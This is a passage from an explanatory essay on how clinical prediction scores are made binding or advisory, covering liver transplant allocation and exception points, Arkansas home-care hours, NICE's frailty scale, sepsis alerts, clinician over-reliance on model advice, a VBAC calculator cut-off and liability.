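naviHealth always described its model as a guide. Other organisations openly make a score binding, and then need a procedure for patients whom the score doesn't fit. Liver transplant services have the most developed procedures, because every exception they grant to one patient delays another. Arkansas used a binding score for home care that left little room for exceptions. NICE had to exclude whole groups of patients from a frailty score within days of recommending it.

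### The case for binding rules

When a doctor overrides QRISK3 and prescribes a statin to a patient with a score of 8%, nobody else goes without one. Donated livers are scarce, so a surgeon who moves one patient up the waiting list moves down other patients he has probably never met. *Experience Since MELD Implementation*, an account of liver allocation in Germany, calls mandatory rules "indispensable" because some people on the list will not get an organ in time.

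Binding rules also make it harder for doctors to favour their own patients. Until February 2002, American hospitals ranked patients for liver transplants with the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which includes a doctor's grading of ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure). Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, report that this score was open to manipulation, which led to inappropriate use of organs. Doctors could raise a patient's score without lying, by grading doubtful cases in the patient's favour. If most doctors did this, the patients of the strictest doctor would fall behind.

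A rule based on blood tests gives two patients with the same results the same priority, whether or not they have a relative as persistent as Holly Hennessy. It also protects doctors from pressure, because they can truthfully tell an angry family that they cannot change the order of the list.

But a bad binding rule repeats the same mistake for every similar patient until someone changes the rule or grants exceptions to it. Germany's 1997 law gave equal weight to time on the waiting list and to the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score. Patients who suddenly got worse had not waited long enough to reach the top of the list, and their risk of dying without an offer was high. Germany changed the rule in December 2006.

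### How MELD ranks patients

The score that replaced the old one in both countries is MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. It estimates a patient's risk of dying within about three months without a transplant. The original formula uses three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 mg/dL scores 15. If her bilirubin rises to 12 and her INR to 2.5, she scores 26 and moves up the list. The current American version of the score also uses sodium, albumin and sex.

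MELD underrates patients whose danger or suffering doesn't show in these tests. A patient with a small tumour in his liver may still have good liver function. With a bilirubin of 1, an INR of 1.2 and a creatinine of 1, he scores 8, although the tumour could grow too large for a transplant while he waits. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts, can cause repeated infections and an itch so severe that patients can't sleep, but the formula includes neither symptom.

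The original formula also underestimated how sick many women were. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a woman with little muscle can have a low reading even when her kidneys are failing. The current version adds points for women to correct for this, so they don't have to ask for exceptions individually.

### Requesting exception points

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the American transplant waiting list. Under OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*, doctors at a transplant programme can request a higher score for a patient whose need is more urgent than the MELD score indicates. A national review board decides each request using written guidance on particular diagnoses.

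The board has separate groups of reviewers for adults with liver cancer, adults with other conditions, and children (OPTN, 2020). Network policy gives the board 21 days to decide an initial request. If the reviewers refuse it, the programme can appeal to the same group, then to an appeals team, and finally to the network's liver committee.

Most patients with a typical liver cancer don't need a vote, because the system automatically approves an exception if the tumour meets set criteria, usually after a six-month wait. The harder requests come from patients just outside the criteria. At a meeting in August 2025, members of the liver committee described two common kinds (OPTN (2025)). Some patients were treated seven months earlier, have no visible tumour, and want to skip the six-month wait. Others have had immunotherapy and still have no detectable tumour two years later. The committee was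 considering redesigning the whole exception system for liver cancer.

### What exceptions cost other patients

Exception points can be too generous. *Fair is fair* describes how they raised the median MELD score at transplant across the United States, while patients with liver-cancer exceptions had better outcomes than others. Patients with exceptions receive some of the available livers, so everyone else has to be sicker to reach the top of the waiting list. This rise in scores is often called MELD inflation. The article also cites a study of nearly 79,000 transplant patients from 2005 to 2012, in which exceptions were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce. If doctors requested exceptions mainly because their patients were dying for lack of livers, we would expect the opposite.

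Regional boards decided exception requests until the network moved them to a national board. OPTN (2017) proposed the change partly to make awards more uniform. It also proposed fixing the standard exception score just below the median score at transplant in the patient's area. If that median is 28 and the exception is three points lower, a patient with liver cancer gets 25, however long he has waited. Patients without exceptions who score 26 or more come before him.

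Evidence from Canada suggests that the size of the award matters. In four Atlantic provinces, patients with liver cancer got 22 points when they joined the list between 2015 and 2020. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma* found that deaths among the other patients fell after the programme tied the award to the median score at transplant. This was one centre's comparison of two periods, so other changes may have contributed. In the United States, patients with liver cancer still have shorter waits, higher transplant rates and lower death rates than other patients, despite successive reforms that delayed and capped their points (*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*).

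Patients with PSC have had the opposite problem. In *Living donor liver transplantation can address disparities in transplant access for patients*, 58% of patients with available symptom data reported itching and 58% reported bile-duct infections, but only 13 of 144 patients (9%) received exception points. Deaths and transplants were about as common with an exception as without one, though a group of 13 is too small to rule out a benefit.

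An exception may also come late. *Outcome stagnation of liver transplantation for primary sclerosing cholangitis* followed 41 patients under MELD. The 26 who gained exception points waited an average of 2.67 years in total, compared with 1.64 years for the rest. They had already spent about two years on the list when the exception took effect, and then waited only 191 more days.

Whether a patient qualifies can also depend on where she lives. Four of the five Canadian provinces in a recent survey gave points for repeated bile-duct infections, but only Ontario had specific criteria for itch, according to *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*.

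### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

The United Kingdom tried to avoid some of these problems with a more detailed score. Since March 2018, its national scheme has ranked most adults waiting for a non-urgent transplant by how much longer they are likely to live with the liver on offer than without it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that researchers had simulated allocation by need, by outcome and by this difference, and that allocation by the difference led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and the most years of life.

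The rules are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). For each donor, the system calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for every eligible patient within 20 kg of the donor's weight. It uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor, such as age and cause of death. In outline:

TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

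The system counts survival only over the next five years. The table shows what that can do to two invented patients.

| Patient | Next five years, without a transplant | Next five years, with this liver | Benefit counted by the score | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 1.1 years | 30 years |
| Aged 62 | 2 years | 4.2 years | 2.2 years | 11 years |

The older patient gets the liver because he is likely to die sooner without it, although the younger one would eventually gain far more life from it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says that the designers chose a five-year period because they lacked longer-term data, and that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. The statement also cites a 2024 modelling study in which the predicted benefit for older patients, even some too well to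 meet the minimum criteria for the list, exceeded that for many younger patients with severe disease.

A benefit score can disadvantage cancer patients partly because it gives low priority to anyone expected to live for years without a transplant. It may rank a man low because his liver works well, even though his tumour could grow until a transplant is no longer possible. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, called for more transparency about how the score works. The charities report that the operators later adjusted the algorithm to address an unintended effect on liver-cancer patients, and ask whether the change worked.

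The score's precision can also mislead. The policy calculates the score to five decimal places and, if two patients still tie, ranks the one with the lower registration number first. A rule has to rank patients even when the model can't distinguish between them, but a difference in the fifth decimal place predicts their survival no better than chance.

### Routes around the UK score

The TBS settles fewer transplants than its name suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants from March 2018 to September 2025. Surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers through offers to patients ranked by the score, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, or a little over a third of the total. The other patients got livers by different routes:

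- People who will die within days without a transplant come first, in order of registration. Certain other groups also come before the TBS list, including children with a liver tumour named hepatoblastoma and people whose long-term liver disease has suddenly led to organ failure. The British Liver Trust says that 70% of people with this kind of organ failure used to die within 28 days.
- Patients with a "variant syndrome", such as severe itch or repeated bile-duct infections, are on a separate list, in order of waiting time. For each suitable liver, the computer makes a random draw that gives this list a 10% chance of going first.
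- Transplant centres choose the recipient themselves when the donor died after the heart stopped (a DCD donor), and for some livers that other centres have declined. DCD livers made up about a quarter of the transplants.

Doctors can choose who gets a DCD liver, but these livers are about twice as likely to fail. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a review of the scheme, still describes them as a lifeline for some people with PSC, because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

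Surgeons can also refuse a liver offered through the TBS, and they often do. Sixty-nine patients received 11 or more offers, and one received 34. Surgeons who refuse a liver can't give it to another of their patients instead. The operators suspended this rule from March to July 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery, and let centres use a liver for any clinically urgent patient.

A separate body, the National Appeals Panel, decides whether a patient who falls outside the standard criteria can join the transplant list. Each of the seven transplant centres except the one making the appeal has a vote, and four votes are enough for approval. The panel considers whether the patient has a better than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. It also considers whether liver disease is likely to kill the patient without a transplant or is making their quality of life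 very poor despite treatment. The panel aims to decide within five working days, or within 12 hours in the most urgent cases. A successful appeal puts the patient on the list but does not raise their position on it.

### The operators' reply and the planned revision

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. The scheme also redirected livers from younger to older patients, which brought their death rates closer together. Its defenders can reasonably argue that this shift isn't a mistake in itself, because older patients had been dying more often on the list.

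The results over a longer period are less clear. The Ninety Month Review reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% across the years of the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic and changes in who joined the list make it hard to tell how much the score affected these figures.

The operators have changed the score several times. In 2021 their statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to update it, and investigated the registration year the model used as its baseline (NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021)). The operators introduced new weights in October 2022 and removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient in May 2023.

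According to PSC Support, the September 2025 draft of a formal review recommended a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and would not use unadjusted age. The draft also proposed standard exception points for certain diagnoses, a calculator for people to check their own priority, and an appeals process for patients who think theirs is wrong. PSC Support backed these changes but complained that the operators had still not made some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier.

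NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, and Lisa Mumford will lead its implementation. The allocation policy in force from October 2025 still uses the TBS.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

A liver score ranks patients for scarce donor livers, whereas Arkansas used a binding score to decide how much home care disabled people received. The state's Medicaid programme had let nurses assess each person and set their weekly hours with a home carer. In 2016 it began using a system that sorted people into groups by their questionnaire answers and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Nurses still visited and entered the answers, but could no longer add hours for someone who needed them.

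In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), people with severe physical disabilities who sued the state said that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, leaving them with too few to meet their needs. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32.

The litigation also revealed coding errors. The software didn't properly account for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, so some people got fewer hours than the state's own method should have given them. A nurse with discretion might have noticed that a man who couldn't get out of bed alone had too few hours and given him more, even if she knew nothing about the code. The new rule didn't let nurses change the hours, even when they saw a problem.

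A lower court temporarily stopped the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. It agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, and held that they did not have to go through the agency's own appeals first. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. These rulings addressed how the state adopted the algorithm and what would happen to the plaintiffs while the case was pending, and did not rule out using an algorithm to set someone's hours.

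### NICE's frailty score

In its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (March 2020), NICE told hospitals to assess every adult for frailty on admission, using the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), and a patient's score depends largely on how much help they need with everyday tasks. The guideline's flowchart for critical care decisions separated patients who scored under 5 and wanted such care from those who scored 5 or more.

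NICE's guidelines are formally advisory, and this one also told doctors to consider other illnesses and the patient's wishes. But hospitals expected to run short of intensive-care beds, and a tired doctor could easily have treated a cut-off in a flowchart as a rule. *Update from Thursday 2 April 2020* (2020), by the learning disability charity Mencap, warned that people who need help with cooking, money or washing might not get intensive care.

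The problem comes from the reference class. When an 85-year-old can no longer wash without help, her health is often failing. A 30-year-old with cerebral palsy may have needed the same help all his life and be otherwise well. The scale gives them similar scores, but his score doesn't predict the same chance of surviving on a ventilator as hers.

Paul Chrisp (2024), then at NICE, told the National Autistic Society that this consequence "was not intended", in an email that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry later published. NICE quickly changed the guideline, on 25 March, so that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and should assess them individually instead. The amended flowchart, which Hempsons' *Coronavirus and Critical Care* (2020) reproduces, limits the scale to patients over 65 who are not in the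 excluded groups. NICE's *Assessment* (2021) kept the exclusions.

Excluding a group is faster than judging appeals one at a time, and a patient struggling to breathe can't wait for a panel. But the exclusion still misses some people it should cover. A 70-year-old woman with slowly progressing multiple sclerosis may have used a wheelchair for 20 years and be otherwise healthy, but the exclusion may not cover her because her disability isn't strictly stable. For patients it does cover, the exclusion removes an unsuitable score without providing a better estimate. The doctor still has to predict whether the patient would survive intensive care, and could make the same assumptions about disability without using a score.

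### Who can depart from each score

The table compares the routes the four systems offer. The first UK row is about priority on the list, and the second is about getting onto it.

| System | Who may depart from the score | Evidence needed | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD in the US | A national board, at the programme's request | Urgency that the score misses, judged by written guidance | Up to 21 days; automatic for standard cases | Three levels of appeal |
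| TBS in the UK | For DCD livers, the transplant centre; for ranked livers, it can only refuse | The centre's judgement of need and fit | At the time of the offer | Monitoring of the scheme, but no individual appeal over priority |
| Joining the UK list | A panel of the other transplant centres | Expected survival, and need or quality of life | Five working days, or 12 hours if most urgent | A new appeal only with new information |
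| Arkansas home care | Nurses could not; people affected could appeal or sue | In court, likely harm and a probable legal flaw | The 2017 ruling came more than a year after the change | The courts |
| NICE's frailty scale | The treating doctor | Age under 65, a stable disability, a learning disability or autism | At once | No prior approval |

Speed matters most when the patient can't safely wait. The organisation can continue care that is already under way until someone decides the case, as the Arkansas court ordered. That would also have protected Frances Walter, who had to pay for her own nursing care while she appealed. A transplant service can't hold a liver for weeks while a board considers a request, so its exceptions have to be quick or already in place when a liver arrives. Of 118 adults whom the UK panel approved from 2011 to 2020, ten came off the list because they had become too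 ill.

### Narrow or wide exceptions

Making exceptions hard to get protects the other patients on the list and limits the risk, described earlier, that clinicians find too many exceptions. But it leaves more of the unusual patients with a score that doesn't fit them. Making exceptions easier to get helps more of these patients, but it also helps anyone whose doctors are good at requesting them.

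Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients on a waiting list, and the score badly underrates ten at each. Hospital A has staff to prepare requests, and it asks for exceptions for all ten and for 20 patients who don't need one. Hospital B is short of staff and asks for exceptions for five of its ten and for ten patients who don't need one. A strict board approves 60% of the justified requests and 10% of the rest. A lenient board approves every justified request and half of the others. In the last row, a computer instead applies fixed criteria to every patient without waiting for a request. At each hospital, it finds eight of the ten underrated patients and wrongly includes two others.

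| Procedure | Exceptions at hospital A | Exceptions at hospital B | Justified, out of 20 | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict board | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Lenient board | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Fixed criteria for everyone | 10 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

Hospital A gets twice as many exceptions as hospital B under either board, because neither board can grant an exception that a patient's doctors don't request. A stricter board grants fewer undeserved exceptions, but hospital A still gets the same share of them. Fixed criteria remove hospital A's advantage if both hospitals record the relevant facts equally well.

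Systems can use fixed criteria only for things that can be measured. Doctors can measure the size of a tumour on a scan, which helps to explain why liver cancer has a standard exception in the United States. Itch is harder to measure, and PSC Support accepts that validated tools for quality of life are lacking in this context. One patient in the charities' statement had a transplant at 39, after more than three years on the list. By the second year, the patient was too ill to work and spent the days napping on the sofa. A formula based on survival does not include that information, so someone has to present it to a person who can act on it.

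Standard exceptions can also shift the advantage from individuals with good advocates to groups with good advocates. Patient charities have helped get quality of life considered for the new UK score, but people with a rarer disease may have no charity. If a standard award is too large, as it seems to have been for liver cancer, the error applies to everyone who qualifies, whereas a single overly generous board decision affects far fewer people.

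Approval rates alone can't show whether a procedure is too narrow, because they leave out patients whose centres never appealed. The UK's National Appeals Panel approved 128 of 149 appeals (86%) between 2011 and 2020, but it received only about 15 a year, in a country where more than 1,000 people join the liver transplant list each year. The centres may have put forward every suitable patient, or they may have held back cases they expected to lose.

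The results after transplant don't settle this either. Of the 95 adults who had a transplant after a successful appeal, 90% survived five years, compared with about 83% nationally for standard first transplants that were not urgent, so the panel was clearly not wasting livers. It could probably have approved more patients if even the weakest approved cases did that well, but the 90% is an average and doesn't show how those cases did. These patients were also young, with a median age of 39. None of the 19 adults the panel turned down, most of whom had cancer, had a transplant after the appeal, so nobody knows how they would have done with one.

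To find out whether an exception procedure works, its operators need to look for eligible patients who never applied. They could take a random sample of patients without exceptions, have reviewers who don't know the hospital or the family read the notes, and count how many should have had one. If the missed patients come mostly from certain hospitals or poorer areas, staff there should screen everyone, as Monash Health did when it told staff to ask every parent the same question. If most of them share a diagnosis, the formula may need to account for its effects so that these patients don't have to request an exception.

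## Does an advisory model stay advisory?

A clinician who disagrees with an advisory model can decide otherwise without needing an exception. That freedom protects patients only if clinicians notice correct advice and depart from incorrect advice, and researchers have found clinicians failing to do each. A clinic can also turn advice into a rule, as some American maternity clinics did with a calculator meant for counselling.

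### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did badly in independent tests. In a University of Michigan study, its c-statistic was 0.63 and it produced about 109 alerts for each true case, according to the review *Transforming sepsis management*. Some of its apparent performance came from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis. Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

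*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version. It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of those visits. The new model did better than the old one at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The researchers also counted how many alerts staff would have to check to find one true case, a number that depends on how soon after the alert sepsis has to develop.

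| Sepsis develops within | Alerts to check for each true case |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| The rest of the hospital stay | 4 to 8 |

If each check takes five minutes, staff spend two to three hours finding one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, and the model still misses four cases in ten. A hospital also can't copy another hospital's threshold, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

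### One model, two c-statistics

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model at three hospitals around Boston. They ran it silently, so staff saw no alerts. At a threshold of 25, it flagged 62% of sepsis cases in advance, typically by two hours, and raised about six false alarms for each true one. With the alerts switched on, staff at the three hospitals would have had about 58 flagged patients a day, of whom about eight would have developed sepsis.

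When the researchers evaluated the model using the highest score from each hospital visit, the c-statistic was 0.86. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each true one. The first method makes the model look more accurate for two reasons. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the scores from the eight hours before onset and discards any earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a nurse has to respond to each alert without knowing what will happen later.

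Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each sepsis alert, the c-statistic fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute that followed blocked the alert that would have come in time.

These results come from one hospital group, which used the model without adjusting it to local patients. All four health systems in the larger study had adjusted it, and the c-statistic for individual scores there was 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon.

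### How staff respond

Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop attending to alerts after too many false ones, is often blamed for the high override rates for drug safety alerts described earlier. Sepsis alerts can get more attention. In a 2022 study by Henry and colleagues of another sepsis system, TREWS, at five American hospitals, doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Patients with sepsis whose alert was confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier than other patients with sepsis. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians probably confirm an alert fastest when sepsis is obvious, and those patients would have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

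Better evidence on outcomes requires a trial. In the randomised trial of CONCERN, the warning system based on nurses' charting, patients had a lower risk of death in the units that used it, so warnings can help. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they say research is still needed on whether Epic's new model reduces them.

As with drug alerts, a hospital can't tell from the number of dismissed alerts whether staff were right to dismiss them. If 4% of alerts are correct, a nurse who checks the patient, sees nothing wrong and moves on has responded sensibly. The hospital therefore needs to record whether anyone went to the bedside.

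### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The best-known test of it with a clinical prediction model is an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in each patient.

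In some cases the clinicians also saw predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were chest X-rays highlighting the areas that had influenced the prediction. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

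| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have helped clinicians spot the biased models, because the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

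Without explanations, biased advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. If these figures held in practice, a model would still raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about one prediction in five was biased in this way. But the errors from biased advice might all fall on patients over 80, and the average would not show this. The clinicians worked from written cases and could not examine anyone, so they probably relied on the model more than they would on a ward.

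Experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Only a very poor product would be wrong 30% of the time, so the study measures how readers react to a wrong suggestion, not how often they would meet one in practice.

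### Newer studies of over-reliance

More recent research has mostly tested large language models, which give advice in fluent prose, with mixed results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias towards a language model even when it was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested software that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It also found a sign of over-reliance.

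The same paper describes an earlier randomised study with the opposite problem, in which physicians evidently made little use of good advice. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning about written cases, although the model did well on those cases by itself.

Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help, and it did little better than guessing. The two groups' notes also did not differ detectably in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the results would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and a comparison of whole groups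 could miss a few patients for whom a doctor followed a bad suggestion.

As in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes the results. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second gain was not significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. For example, a doctor has no quick way to check a predicted 34% risk of death, whereas she can check a claim about potassium against the laboratory result.

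### How a birth calculator became a gate

So far the clinician has been free to ignore the advice, even if she used that freedom badly. A clinic can take that freedom away. The clearest example is a calculator for women who are pregnant again after a caesarean. They can usually schedule another caesarean or attempt labour, which may end in a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) or an unplanned caesarean.

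Doctors used to tell women that between 60% and 90% of attempts at vaginal birth after a caesarean succeed. In 2007 a network of American researchers published a calculator that estimates a woman's own chance from facts such as her age, body mass index and the reason for her earlier caesarean. The original version also used race and ethnicity, and its estimates for Black and Hispanic women were on average 5 to 15 percentage points lower than for White women with the same clinical facts.

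In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) studied how clinicians used the calculator at four American sites in 2019 and 2020. They interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. One clinician described a policy at her site under which women who scored below 63% had a caesarean, and doctors could offer a VBAC to those who scored above it.

No regulator or professional body had imposed that rule. It seems to have developed through a series of steps, each of which was reasonable:

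- Research found that women with scores below 60% who attempted labour had twice as many complications as women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean.
- Hospitals began to require trainees to calculate the score for every patient, and senior doctors asked to see it.
- Doctors in group practices shared their patients and wanted to give consistent advice. One described a colleague who proposed "a line in the sand" for the whole group.
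- One site set up a quality project to find clinicians who might be wrongly supporting low-scoring women. Staff could not complete a patient's chart without putting her score into one of four bands.

By the last step, doctors who departed from the score could expect colleagues to ask why, but some still did so. A patient the researchers call Destiny had a score of 12%, and her obstetrician had counselled her at length and supported her wish to attempt labour. When she came in to be induced, the doctor on call complained that nobody had counselled her properly. Her obstetrician defended the plan, and Destiny had a vaginal birth. Under the definitions used here, the calculator had become nearly binding at that site without any change to its formula, much as nH Predict did once case managers had targets tied to it.

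### What the cut-off did to patients

Of every 100 women who score 55%, about 55 would give birth vaginally if they all attempted labour. Under a 63% cut-off, all 100 have a caesarean, and the clinic never finds out how many would have succeeded.

The evidence about complications doesn't determine the right cut-off for a particular woman. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists noted in a 2017 bulletin that vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) is associated with fewer complications in future pregnancies. A woman who hopes for three more children therefore has more to gain from attempting labour than a woman with the same score who wants no more, but a single cut-off doesn't distinguish between them.

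The cut-off also restricted access to VBAC but not to scheduled caesarean. A woman with a score of 77% chose a scheduled caesarean, and nobody tried to stop her. When a Black woman with a score of 25% asked about a VBAC, her obstetrician replied that they would schedule a caesarean, without mentioning the calculator. She learned that her weight, age and race had lowered her score only after she asked for the reasons.

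Another patient had a Hispanic mother and a White father. Her score was 40% if she was recorded as Hispanic and 56% if she was recorded as White, and her doctor encouraged her to choose White. At a site with a cut-off, that choice could determine which types of birth a woman was offered.

The study covered only 31 patients, and the researchers chose some of the clinicians because they had used the calculator, so it can't establish how common cut-offs were. It does describe in detail how a cut-off can develop.

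### What the professional bodies recommend

The guidance never supported a cut-off that overrides the patient. ACOG's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* recommends that the patient make the final decision after counselling, in consultation with her obstetrician. The American College of Nurse-Midwives' *Care of the Pregnant Person with a History of Cesarean Birth* (2025) describes access to VBAC as a right and bases the decision on the patient's preferences along with the benefits and risks. The calculator's developers removed race and ethnicity from it in 2021. The hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian reports that ACOG advised clinicians to use the new version.

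*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean* (Foley, Blee and Hammond, 2025) found that more women attempted labour after that change, but Black patients were still less likely than White patients to have a VBAC. Other things changed over the same years, so the new formula may not explain the rise. A revised formula also changes only which women fall below a cut-off, so a clinic that had a 63% rule can apply it just as strictly to the new scores.

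In Britain, NICE's 2022 guideline on self-harm goes further by ruling out the use of risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. It also rules out sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Staff should instead assess each person's needs and how to keep them safe.

An invented example shows the problem with using such a score to decide who gets treatment. Of 10,000 people who come to hospital after self-harm, 50 later die by suicide. A scale rates 2,000 of the 10,000 as high risk, and 25 of the 50 are among them. The high-risk group's death rate is four times that of the others (1.25% compared with 0.31%), so the scale does identify a group at higher risk. But if the hospital treated only that group, it would turn away half of the people who go on to die, and nearly 99% of those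 it treated would have survived anyway.

NICE and ACOG treat scores differently partly because the decisions differ. A pregnant woman is choosing between two acceptable options and may want to know her chances. Someone who has self-harmed needs help at any score, so a score could mainly add a reason to withhold help. NICE's approach also has a drawback, because staff still have to decide who needs the most urgent care and may rely on private impressions that nobody can check.

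### Liability for following or overriding

Doctors may also treat advice as a rule because they fear being sued. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a competent doctor, and that this caused the harm. A model's output is not that standard, so a doctor can be liable whether she follows the model or overrides it.

A doctor who follows the model and harms the patient cannot defend herself by saying that the software recommended the treatment, if a competent doctor would have seen that it was wrong for this patient. If she overrides the model and the patient is harmed, the record contains a timestamped warning, and the patient's lawyer will ask why she disregarded it. The legal risk of overriding grows as models become common, because a court may come to regard consulting them as part of competent care.

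A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits will want the model and ordinary practice to agree. When they conflict, she has a reason to order another test or ask a colleague to share the decision, even if neither helps the patient. She also has a reason to write down why she overrode the model. A note such as "score does not include her new blood thinner" protects the doctor and gives the hospital the information it needs to judge the override later.

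### Experiments with mock jurors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how the public judges such cases. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose with advice from an AI and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

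When the system recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care less harshly than one who accepted it. Participants seem to have counted both ordinary practice and agreement with the system in a doctor's favor, and they were hardest on a doctor who departed from both.

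In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues published a similar experiment about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if it had also missed it. A hospital that installs such a system may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk when they disagree with it, even if most of its warnings are false.

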